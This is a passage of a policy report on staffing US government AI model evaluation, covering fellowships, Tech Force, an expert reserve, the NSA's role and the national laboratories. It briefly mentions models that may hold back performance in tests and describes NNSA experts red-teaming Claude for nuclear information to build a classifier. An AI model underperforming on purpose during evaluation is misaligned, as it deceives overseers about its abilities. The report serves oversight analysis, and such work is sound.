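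The Horizon Institute for Public Service, founded in 2022, focuses on AI, biotechnology and other emerging technologies. Its *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) describes separate tracks for the executive branch, Congress and think tanks. Junior fellows can go only to think tanks. A new senior level, for people with about 12 or more years' experience, offers jobs such as leading a workstream. All fellows take a ten-week, part-time policy course.

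The figures below are approximate, and the AAAS cohort is for a normal year before the federal cuts of 2025.

| | AAAS | TechCongress | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cohort** | About 250 | 15 | About 27 |
| **Annual pay** | Around $100,000 | Probably $80,000–$100,000 | $78,000 to over $190,000 |
| **Technical background** | Doctorate, or an engineering master's with experience | Working technologists | Mixed, from engineers to policy specialists |
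| **Retention** | 40–50% stay in policy work | No comparable figure | Over 90% move into policy or government jobs |

Horizon's retention and cohort figures come from Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a machine-compiled page, so they warrant some caution. The gap between Horizon and AAAS may reflect whom the programmes recruit more than how well they treat their fellows. Horizon looks for people who want to move into public service, while many AAAS fellows are academics taking a break from research. Neither figure shows how many fellows stay in the office that trained them, and a former fellow who joins a think tank counts as a success for the programme even though the agency has lost them.

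### Policy knowledge and testing skill

A policy fellow learns what each agency has the power to do, how a bill becomes law and whom to call before a decision, all of which is valuable in AI oversight. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, its own testing centre had little influence on the decision. Someone in the deciding office who could read an evaluation might have helped. A fellow on a Senate committee who has never run a test could still draft a clause requiring companies to hand over complete logs of theirs.

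These programmes don't teach anyone to elicit a model's best performance. None seems to publish a count of fellows who do hands-on evaluation, but the number is probably tiny. Congressional offices don't test models, so the figure for TechCongress should be about zero. If a third of a Horizon Institute for Public Service cohort goes to the executive branch, and one in five of those joins a testing team, Horizon supplies about two evaluators a year. That may be too high, since Horizon describes the posts as full-time policy roles.

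### The emergency schemes of 2026

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026 made the shortage of experts much more urgent. In June, Horizon launched an AI Rapid Response Fellowship for people who could be useful in an executive branch office from their first day. *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026) lists salaries of $170,000 to more than $200,000 for most fellows, and at least $250,000 for senior ones. The minimum senior salary is roughly equal to the normal federal limit on total pay. Evaluation experience is one of many qualifications Horizon accepts, alongside cybersecurity, biosecurity and China policy, and the advertisement gives as much weight to the ability to write a clear memo.

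Applications closed on 22 July. Horizon had apparently published no placements by early December, so it is hard to tell whether the scheme was in fact rapid. Some of the offices that most need help may also struggle to supervise the people placed there. Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?* notes that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks, had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director.

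The US Tech Force is much larger. OPM, the federal personnel agency, launched it in December 2025 to bring in about 1,000 technologists a year, mostly early in their careers, for one or two years. They are federal employees, and the agencies they join pay for them. According to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026), only 10 had started work by May and about 60 by June, but about 500 had by 17 November. That is half the target for the first cohort. At the pace since June, the program would reach 1,000 around May 2027.

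A shortage of applicants can't explain the delay. Mahmood reports that more than 35,000 people expressed interest in the first month. In June, Kupor told agencies in *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions* (2026) that 1,829 qualified technology candidates, from Tech Force and other schemes, were available to hire immediately. The Energy Department's chief information officer blamed slow onboarding, and another official blamed the legal preference for veterans.

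The Presidential Management Fellowship, which the government closed in 2025, had a similar problem. Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force* points out that about half of the fellowship's finalists in its last ten years never got a federal job. OPM chose the finalists, but agencies had to hire them and pay OPM an $8,000 fee for each. Tech Force also separates selection from hiring. Still, its 500 people in eleven months is about twice what the previous administration's AI hiring drive managed in a year.

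Very few Tech Force recruits are likely to be evaluators. Its listed projects are AI implementation, application development, data modernisation and digital services. The Institute for Law & AI wants OPM to add evaluation, partly because it would attract people who can't easily get that experience elsewhere. A related scheme, War Force, is looking for hundreds of engineers for the Pentagon, according to Jamison's *OPM, DOW Launch War Force Recruiting Initiative* (2026).

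Tech Force draws on technology companies' staff. About 30 companies, including OpenAI, Google's public sector arm, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, signed up at the start and can nominate employees. OPM promised participants senior managers "sourced directly from industry". Most of the junior engineers seem to come through open recruitment, so the companies' influence is greatest among managers. There seems to be no public figure for how many of the 500 came from partner companies.

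Tech Force nominees have to resign or take unpaid leave, but the program expects that they can keep deferred pay such as unvested shares, subject to a review of each case. An engineer on leave from OpenAI with unvested shares has a stronger tie to the company than a former employee who has sold everything. That tie would matter a great deal on a team that tests OpenAI's models, but little on one that repairs a benefits website.

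The third scheme, the AI National Security Strategic Reserve, is meant to be a pool of outside experts whom the government can call on. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, gave OPM 120 days to "initiate efforts to establish" it, which is a very easy deadline to meet. The deadline passed around the start of October, and by early December OPM seems to have announced no members, budget or rules. The memorandum also gives the Commerce Department no role, so even a working reserve might do little for the department's testing centre. Small Wars Journal (2026) calls the idea "novel and untested" and expects trouble with clearances, intellectual property and pay.

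### Why emergency hiring is slow

*Building AI Surge Capacity*, by O'Brien, Williams and colleagues, makes the fullest argument for a reserve of outside experts. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, produced it with Cambridge ERA, a research organisation, and the Institute for Law & AI. The report argues that most of the experts who could help in an AI emergency work outside government, and that the government would need them within days or weeks. But even the faster federal hiring routes routinely take three to six months.

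Security clearances are one obstacle to bringing in outside experts. A Secret clearance usually takes several months, and the highest clearances can take more than a year. Crisis work will often require a clearance that only US citizens can get, which excludes many AI experts in America. Rules on past drug use deter other experts, particularly in Silicon Valley.

Ethics rules can also discourage experts from taking short government tours. An expert who joins for six weeks has little reason to sell valuable shares, and restrictions on later work could last far longer than the job. Agencies can't easily see whom the others are recruiting, so they could end up competing for the same few people. Many hiring managers also lack the technical knowledge to tell which candidates are good.

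Each legal route has a limitation. The 1970 act excludes companies. Agencies can appoint experts and consultants from companies, but not to do work that regular employees already do. Schedule A, the special authority behind Tech Force, allows a wider range of work but provides no way to share the cost with an employer.

O'Brien and colleagues propose that the government prepare before a crisis. Agencies would list the experts they already have, train recruiters to assess AI specialists and create a faster clearance process. Contractors would agree in advance to supply people at short notice, and a new hiring authority would let agencies bring in company staff. The most ambitious proposal is a reserve corps whose members would already have clearances, train together and have job protection similar to military reservists'. Mahmood suggests a smaller version at the Pentagon, in which people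 would serve up to 130 days a year without leaving their companies.

The case for preparation is strong, and it needn't cost much. Training 200 reservists for ten days a year would cost about $1.5 million in pay at the top ordinary federal rate, before clearances and administration. The argument against permanent staff is weaker. O'Brien and colleagues consider it prohibitively expensive to keep hundreds of specialists at competitive salaries. Three hundred people at $1 million each would cost $300 million a year, which is a lot for a testing centre but not for a national security programme. Federal pay limits are a more serious obstacle to hiring them than the total cost.

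A reserve also wouldn't end the government's dependence on the labs, because many of its best members would work for them. If one company's model caused the crisis, that company's staff would know the most about it, but they would also have the largest conflict of interest, and their employer would need them too. A sensible reserve would recruit from several labs, universities and security firms. When it investigated a company's model, that company's employees would serve as witnesses, and people from elsewhere would judge the evidence.

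### The dispute over who pays

In October 2023 Politico reported that Horizon fellows, funded by Open Philanthropy, were working on AI in influential congressional offices and federal agencies. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It had earlier run its own fellowship, which placed 15 people from its first class in AI or biosecurity policy. Longterm Wiki lists $2.9 million in start-up money for Horizon from Open Philanthropy, and another $11.8 million in 2023 from Good Ventures, the couple's foundation.

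The critics worried mainly about the funder's links to AI companies. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its head at the time, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. The critics argued that the fellows were shifting Congress's attention from present harms to distant catastrophic risks, and steering lawmakers towards licensing rules that could protect the leading labs from competition.

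Horizon replied, in essence, that it was independent of its funder, did not tell fellows what to think and left their work to the host offices. This answers the charge that the foundation gives fellows instructions, for which there is little evidence. It doesn't fully answer the subtler concern that a funder can change what Congress focuses on by paying only for experts in certain subjects, even if every expert is honest and independent. How much that happened is very hard to measure, because offices that already cared about AI risk were also more likely to ask for a fellow.

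Other sources of money have problems too. In December 2023 Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had helped pay for a group of AAAS fellows working on AI in the Senate. Funding from a foundation with links to the labs is at least less direct than funding from the labs themselves.

The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, a US Senate bill from Todd Young, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, would deal with part of this. Outside fellows doing AI work for an agency under the act would have to certify that they will perform no inherently governmental functions, and inspectors general would report every year on who pays the fellows. But the rules would apply only to agencies, and the 2023 dispute was largely about Congress. They would also not cover Tech Force managers on leave from technology companies, because those managers are federal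 employees.

Philanthropy replaces dependence on labs with a probably milder dependence on foundations, which usually have less money at stake in a test result. But a foundation can stop paying, and an office that has relied on free experts for years may then have no budget to replace them. Congress could fund a cohort of Horizon's size for about $5 million a year, assuming $200,000 per fellow including overheads. That would remove most of the concern for much less than the cost of a serious testing centre. Until then, fellowships should publish their funders and each fellow's placement, and offices should keep fellows away from decisions in which a funder has a direct financial interest.

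### Cost, speed and depth

The entries below are estimates. Tech Force's salary figure comes from Mahmood's proposal that $50 million could cover a third of the pay of 1,000 fellows, which implies an average of $150,000.

| Scheme | Cost to the government | Time to first useful work | Hardest task it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon or TechCongress | Mainly office and supervision costs | Nine months to a year from application | Understanding a report and advising on it |
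| AI Rapid Response Fellowship | Mainly office and supervision costs | Meant to be a few months | Advice, and established tests for some fellows |
| Tech Force | About $150,000 in salary, plus benefits and overheads | Five months for the first ten people, eleven for 500 | Established tests, after training |
| Strategic Reserve | Pay for days worked, plus clearances and training | Days, once it exists | Judging a safety argument, if it includes experienced researchers |

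A testing body could best use Tech Force by taking five or six software engineers at once, putting them through an evaluation course and having an experienced evaluator manage them. They could be running established tests within about six months, leaving 18 months of useful work in a two-year term. The Institute for Law & AI also recommends letting people who finish the programme move into permanent federal jobs without competing again. Without a route like this, the testing body would have to start over with a new group every two years.

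## Using the technical staff of intelligence and security agencies

Outside experts can wait months for a security clearance before they start a government job. Intelligence and security agencies already employ technical staff with clearances, including some whose job is to break into computer networks. In June 2026 the United States made the head of its signals intelligence agency, the National Security Agency (NSA), responsible for deciding which AI models have dangerous hacking abilities. In Britain a civilian institute tests models for these abilities, and the agencies supply people and advice.

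### What the agencies can test

Tens of thousands of people work at the NSA's headquarters compound in Maryland (VandeHei, 2026, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*). Most of them surely aren't hackers, but the agency's hackers have done nearly everything that a cyber evaluation tests a model on, including finding unknown flaws, moving from one machine to the next and staying hidden. Their threat intelligence, or knowledge of how particular governments and criminal groups attack, also helps them choose what to test. For example, if real attackers usually fail because defenders notice them, a test of stealth is more useful than another test of writing malicious code.

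Agency staff are also used to opponents who hide things, which should help when a model may be holding back in a test.

| Evaluation task | What agency staff can contribute | What they mostly lack |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Realistic targets, attack experience and judgement of the results | Practice in eliciting a model's best performance |
| Weapons | Intelligence on who is trying to build them | Nuclear and biological expertise, much of it in national laboratories |
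| Persuasion | Knowledge of foreign influence campaigns | Experience of running experiments on the public |
| Alignment (whether a model pursues the aims its developer intended) | A habit of suspicion and skill at setting traps | Research experience with models' internal workings |
| Social effects, such as emotional dependence | Very little | Psychologists, economists and long-term studies |

Some of these gaps would be hard to fill by hiring. For example, an intelligence agency that ran persuasion experiments on its own citizens would alarm people even if the experiments were legal and harmless.

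The supply of advanced chips limits the advantage that agencies get from their secure computers. If an agency tests a model on the developer's servers, the developer might be able to see the classified test. Running a copy in a secure government facility avoids that, but the agency needs enough chips to do so. In 2026, The Next Web reported that a chip shortage had left American spy agencies unable to fully install or test the latest AI tools. The White House approved a secret $9 billion request to buy more chips, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026). That is 900 times the civilian testing centre's annual appropriation, although the chips are for intelligence work of all kinds.

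### The American testing process

The NSA created its AI Security Center in 2023, mainly to protect AI systems from theft and attack. The centre belongs to a part of the agency that works with defence contractors and other companies. By mid-2026 it was also working on evaluations with CAISI, the civilian testing centre, according to the Horizon Institute for Public Service.

In May 2026 the intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, disagreed over who should evaluate models, according to a Washington Post report cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, largely settled the dispute in the NSA's favour. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, which defends civilian networks, 60 days to set up the evaluation process.

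The three agencies had to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models meet it after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other Pentagon officials. The agencies had to consult NIST, the measurement agency that houses CAISI, when they designed the process, but NIST is not listed among those the director consults about the decision.

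A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development would qualify. If it would, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", who are meant to help protect critical infrastructure. The developer and the government can choose some of those partners together. For example, a company that planned to give a model to banks and power companies on 31 March could give it to the government on 1 March, and the public release might come much later.

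A May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Thirty days should be plenty to run existing tests but far too short to build a new one if a model has an unexpected ability.

The order authorises no mandatory licence, and developers can choose whether to hand over a model. But they can't opt out of the classification, as Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, pointed out in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026). The NSA can classify a model using a benchmark that the developer can neither see nor contest, and developers receive the assessments only "as appropriate".

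How freely companies can make that choice depends on what happens if they refuse. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary "in name only". On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would initially release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI's objection to making this kind of process "the long-term default". The agencies had not finished the framework by then, so the episode is evidence of how hard the administration was willing to press a company, but not of how the framework works.

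### What the companion memorandum adds

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which the White House issued three days after the order, gives the NSA more work with the labs. Within 120 days, the AI Security Center was to help develop partnerships with willing companies. The partners might attack models in joint exercises, share threat intelligence, do security research and better protect data centres. The government might also help companies vet their staff. One aim is to stop distillation attacks, in which a rival trains its model on the outputs of another company's model.

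The NSA also had to help write standard methods for testing AI used in national security and a joint strategy for managing its risks. Both were due in early October. The methods go to White House officials for review before publication "where appropriate", so some may never be published. A separate plan for computing power was to include a test range for national security uses, if Congress provided the money.

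NSA staff who guarded a lab's data centres and vetted its employees would learn a lot about how the lab works, including what internal evidence exists. Few officials have any other way to learn this. The drawback is that the NSA would be the lab's security partner while also judging its models.

### How the process has worked so far

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework. Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House had not disclosed the document, the testing metrics or the start date. By early September, federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the secrecy, according to Hale's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains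 hidden*, 2026) and in mid-October.

In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Any such ban must have exceptions, because OpenAI gave AISI a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in late August, "We want access to all the models." He did not disclose whether any developer had provided an unreleased one. The White House had told developers that the programme would not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download. This is a significant gap because, although the NSA can test such a model after its release, nobody can recall it by then.

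In the fullest account of the process, published on 6 December, VandeHei reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slows their release. The administration has rejected or pulled back several models. VandeHei compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" but doesn't name the models or the officials who described the process, so readers can't tell whether these decisions were good.

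The same article describes a case in which the agency's expertise mattered. Since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the NSA and the civilian centre about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked the companies to pause the work, partly because China might steal it, though it is unclear whether they all did. Apart from NIST's cryptographers, few civilian officials could have judged how serious the problem was.

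VandeHei calls the NSA the only federal agency able to test top models by attacking them. That seems too strong, since the civilian centre has tested them for years, but the NSA has far more people to do it.

### The British arrangement

GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, also attacks and defends networks. Its public defensive arm is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, joined the advisory board of AISI's predecessor in 2023, and Transformer counts the NCSC among the institute's government partners. The NCSC helped review the design of AISI's Zero Energy cyber range, which is the clearest public example of the partnership.

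Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, became AISI's interim director in September 2025 and stayed until the following summer. One appointment is weak evidence for recruiting from the agencies, and AISI doesn't seem to publish how many of its staff came from them. But it suggests that a director from signals intelligence can lead an institute without narrowing it to cyber work, because AISI still has teams for chemistry and biology and for AI's influence on people.

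British intelligence agencies have depended on AISI, a civilian body, for model access. In April 2026, the NSA's British counterparts said they had access to Mythos through AISI, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In the American process, the NSA deals directly with developers, and the civilian centre has a smaller role.

### Whether an intelligence agency should be the judge

OpenAI and others argue that a civilian agency should do the evaluations. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that OpenAI called for a stronger CAISI the same week as the executive order. Some officials also thought the order gave others work that CAISI already did.

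A company has good reasons to want a civilian body to check its models. Such a body can more easily publish its findings, and can study biology, persuasion and alignment as well as hacking. Foreign customers may also distrust a model if its only government check came from a spy agency.

A sceptic could reply that companies have an interest in a weaker examiner, and that CAISI, a civilian body, had perhaps 30 technical staff. The White House stopped CAISI's public reports in June, so civilian status didn't protect its independence. An evaluator also needs classified intelligence to judge whether a model would help a hostile state do something it can't already do.

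These are good arguments for involving the NSA, but it could be involved without running the whole process. Budd, the Republican senator who praised the agency's "world-class cybersecurity expertise", asked the White House to let the NSA and CAISI work together. That would be closer to the British arrangement and is probably the better design. The NSA would supply secret tests and people who know how to attack networks, while CAISI, the civilian body, would deal with the developers, cover other subjects and publish what it could.

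The stronger reason not to leave everything to the NSA is that it has an interest in using what it finds. Its director also leads US Cyber Command, which runs military operations in cyberspace. Defense One, citing the New York Times, reports that the NSA has used Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. An agency that wants a model for its own operations may be slow to publicise what the model can do.

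The NSA has been in a similar position before. It reportedly kept a Windows flaw secret for more than five years so it could use it, and told Microsoft only after someone had stolen the tool that exploited it. The 2017 WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals, used that tool.

The recent encryption case is more reassuring. The NSA warned the public sooner than the companies expected, although months after the private conversations began. The executive order also created a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate how software flaws are fixed. It should help with individual flaws, but it doesn't settle how much the NSA should disclose about a model that can find thousands of them.

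Intelligence agencies are not safe from politics either. Parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during the administration's own export-control dispute with Anthropic. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whose job includes overseeing the NSA, has also led the White House's Super Intelligence Force since October, as Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports.

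### What secrecy does to an evaluation

Some secrecy is necessary, because if the NSA published its benchmark, developers could train their models on it and attackers might learn new techniques. But an evaluator can keep the test secret and still publish the results, as NIST has done in its face recognition tests for more than 20 years.

Secret results are harder to correct. AISI published the router error in Zero Energy, so readers could allow for it. If the NSA made the same mistake on a classified range, it might overrate a model, and the developer could lose months without learning why. Underrating a model would be worse, because poor elicitation could make a dangerous model look safe and no outsider would be able to object.

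The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. It proposes that the evaluation standards be checked by research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money. NIST would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The centres would probably catch technical mistakes. But they work under contract to the Pentagon, which also contains the NSA, so they would be a weaker check on the agency's interest in using models.

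Classified findings are also of little use to civil regulators. A bank supervisor can't ask a bank to fix a problem the bank isn't cleared to hear about, and a court can't easily uphold a penalty based on a test the company has never seen. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* presents the benchmark as scaffolding for a workable mandatory system. It could be, but the government would first have to give developers the evidence against them and a way to appeal.

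### What this route costs and how fast it is

Nobody outside government can calculate what the NSA spends on evaluation, because the United States publishes its total intelligence spending but not the agency's share. Britain publishes one combined figure for its three main intelligence agencies. At the $350,000 benchmark for a technical post, ten specialists would cost $3.5 million a year. The NSA already employs such people, so using them for evaluation would mainly mean giving up other work they would do, such as defending military networks.

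Using these agencies' technical staff is probably the fastest route for cyber evaluation. The American framework took two months from order to completion. A hacker who already has a security clearance could probably help design a test within weeks and run one independently after two or three months of practice with AI models, while someone hired from a lab would probably still be waiting to start.

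Technical staff at intelligence and security agencies have enough cyber expertise to design new tests against well-defended targets. They could also judge a developer's argument that thieves won't be able to steal a model. They would need help judging an argument that the model will behave safely, because that depends on how the developer trained it.

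## Using the US Department of Energy's national laboratories

Many of the American scientists who understand nuclear and biological weapons work at the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories. According to the *Department of Energy AI Act*, a 2024 Senate bill, the laboratories employ over 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers. If one in a thousand of them could help test AI models, that would be over 40 people, more than the 30 or so technical staff at CAISI, the US testing centre.

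### What the laboratories are

The federal government pays for the laboratories, but contractors run all but one. The University of California, for example, runs Lawrence Berkeley. The scientists work for the contractors, so the ordinary federal pay scale and hiring rules don't apply to them. Many stay for their whole careers, which makes the laboratories a more permanent source of expertise than visiting professors or fellows.

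Three of the laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, design and maintain nuclear weapons for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Energy Department. They have classified facilities and, according to the Horizon Institute for Public Service, deep expertise in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Lawrence Livermore, Oak Ridge and Argonne have some of the world's most powerful supercomputers. The laboratories' machines were the first to host frontier models in classified settings.

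### How another agency commissions work

The laboratories also work for other agencies through what the Energy Department calls Strategic Partnership Projects. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long used the laboratories for reactor experiments. A testing centre that wanted help would first agree on the tasks, schedule and budget with a laboratory's scientists. It would then sign an agreement with the Energy Department, which holds the contract with the laboratory. The department checks that the work suits the laboratory, won't disrupt its other programmes and doesn't compete with private companies. The centre transfers the money, and the department adds the work to the laboratory's contract.

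This saves the centre from hiring anyone or running a competition between suppliers, but the laboratories are known for heavy administration. In August 2026 the Department of Energy cut some of their operating rules. Its *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026) acknowledges that Congress, its auditors and others had been pointing out unnecessary complexity for more than three decades. It is too early to tell whether the changes will speed up commissioned work.

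### The nuclear classifier

The laboratories' best-documented work on AI safety is a classifier that they and the NNSA built with Anthropic in 2025. The program had to distinguish conversations in which someone might be seeking help with a nuclear weapon from the far more common ones about nuclear power, medicine or policy. Anthropic lacked the secret knowledge needed to decide which questions were worrying, and it couldn't show the NNSA its users' conversations.

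From April 2024, NNSA experts tried to get Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to reveal sensitive nuclear information. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. After a year of testing, the NNSA wrote a list of warning signs that it could legally share with Anthropic, which turned the list into a classifier.

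They then needed test conversations that were neither secret nor private. Anthropic used examples from the NNSA to generate artificial prompts, some concerning and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier, and the NNSA checked whether the results matched the correct labels. Anthropic adjusted the classifier in response, and they repeated the process.

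The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, and 96.2% of its labels were correct overall. Together, these percentages imply that about 73% of the prompts were concerning. A set of 300 would therefore contain 81 harmless prompts and 219 concerning ones, of which the classifier would have missed about 11.

Real conversations are very different from that mixture, and even with no false alarms on about 81 harmless prompts, the actual false-alarm rate could be almost 4%. Suppose the rate is only 1%, and 20 of every 100,000 conversations about nuclear subjects are dangerous. The classifier would catch about 19 of the 20, but would also flag about 1,000 harmless ones. Anthropic also adjusted the classifier between rounds of testing, so it may have scored better than it would on prompts written by someone new.

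The classifier made such mistakes once Anthropic started using it on some real conversations. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged people who were only discussing the news. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's red team, whose members didn't know it was running. Anthropic hasn't published a detection rate for real conversations, and would struggle to calculate one because nobody knows how many dangerous conversations the classifier missed.

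The NNSA's main contribution was the list of warning signs, which someone hired from a frontier lab could not have written. But Anthropic runs the classifier, so the project gave the government little ability to check independently how well it works. Anthropic planned to share the method with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Neither side seems to have disclosed whether the administration's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 ended their work together.

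### Other testing, and the interagency taskforce

In 2024 Los Alamos National Laboratory announced a study with OpenAI of what the company's models can do in bioscience, and set up a group to assess AI risks. It doesn't seem to have published any results from the study. The Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) describes Livermore's testbed, Mjölnir, as a place to evaluate models that help plan and run the power grid. Those evaluations are useful to an energy department, but they don't show whether a general-purpose model is dangerous.

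Ten of the laboratories joined the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce in November 2024. CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, chaired it. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the other founding members as the Defense Department (including the National Security Agency), the Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Institutes of Health. The members were to lend experts and equipment, develop new tests and jointly red-team models. Their subjects included nuclear, chemical and biological security, hacking, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

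By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part in the taskforce. But no published evaluation seems to carry its name, so outsiders can't tell how much testing it has done. Some of the results may be classified, and its members may have contributed to work that CAISI published under its own name.

The taskforce is also less secure than it was. It was meant to carry out President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which President Trump's memorandum of June 2026 cancelled. That didn't necessarily end the taskforce, since agencies can cooperate without a presidential order, but members can now withdraw their experts more easily.

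### Proposals to give the laboratories more to do

The White House memorandum of June 2026 also called for an AI test range for national security uses. It gave officials 90 days, until early September, to write a secure computing plan that should include the range. The energy secretary was to help with the plan, and a laboratory with classified computers would be an obvious host. But the memorandum doesn't name an operator, and the range depends on funding from Congress. As of early December, the government seems not to have announced a site, budget or opening date.

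A Senate bill would go much further. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. It would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a programme to test models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers would have to take part before releasing such a model, and those that refused would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The programme would run classified tests, attack models as skilled criminals or spies might, and report the results to developers. Within 360 days of enactment, the department would also have to recommend a permanent oversight system to Congress. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

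Ninety days is very little time, given that AISI needed five months to build one cyber range with staff it already had. The bill also authorises no money, so the department would have to pay for the tests from its existing budget until Congress provided more. PolicySoup's tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, listed the bill as still in committee in June 2026. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January.

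By contrast, the 2024 Department of Energy AI Act would have provided $2.4 billion a year for five years for AI research, computing and risk evaluation. AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024) lists the bill as defunct.

Some members of Congress have also discussed moving CAISSI from the Commerce Department to the Energy Department. Transformer reported in mid-2026 that they worried that testing models for danger conflicted with Commerce's main job of promoting economic growth. The Energy Department has supercomputers and experience in national security work. In 2025, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, named it as one possible home for tests of chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

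These discussions have not led to a firm proposal. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House science committee considered in June 2026, calls for a study of moving the centre out of NIST, but only to another part of the Commerce Department. Transformer expected no move to another department soon. FAS has proposed a new national AI laboratory at Commerce instead.

Moving CAISSI to the Energy Department would probably not remove the conflict. The department leads the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created in November 2025 to speed up science with AI and double American research productivity within a decade. The department's secretary, Chris Wright, wants AI companies "free to move fast and develop partners with the labs", as quoted in GovCIO Media & Research's *DOE Accelerates AI Research to Defend Critical Infrastructure*. The department also descends from the promotional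 side of the old Atomic Energy Commission.

### Whether the laboratories are independent of AI companies

The Genesis Mission has tied the laboratories closely to the industry. The Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026) puts the companies' contributions of AI tools and computing at $2.5 billion. About 70 organisations had joined the programme's consortium by November, up from about 40 in July (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). Los Alamos runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer, and Anthropic wants to expand its arrangements with the department. Chip companies have also worked with the laboratories to build new supercomputers, such as Lux at Oak Ridge.

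Both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft would limit Genesis work to about $468 million in 2027. The companies' contributions are more than five times that amount, but they may be spread over several years, and the companies presumably chose how to value their own products.

A laboratory whose scientists rely on free access to a company's model has a reason not to offend the company, because a harsh evaluation could end that access. Even without improper orders, managers can choose safer subjects to test or take longer to approve an awkward report. There seems to be no public evidence that any laboratory has done so, but the laboratories have published so few evaluations that outsiders would be unlikely to notice.

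The reply is that a laboratory has to use a model in order to test it. A chemist who works with a model every day learns where it makes mistakes and what it can do with good instructions, which is much of what elicitation requires. Running the model on the laboratory's own computers also allows classified tests. If the government barred everyone with access to a company's models from evaluating them, it would have no evaluators.

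This is a good argument for access, but it doesn't justify depending on gifts. The government could buy the access its testers need and pay the testers from a budget that the Genesis Mission doesn't control. It could also publish what each company gives each laboratory. If a laboratory relies heavily on one company's models, a different laboratory could make the final judgement of those models. With 17 laboratories, this should be fairly easy to arrange for most subjects, but it would be harder for nuclear weapons, because only three have the full expertise.

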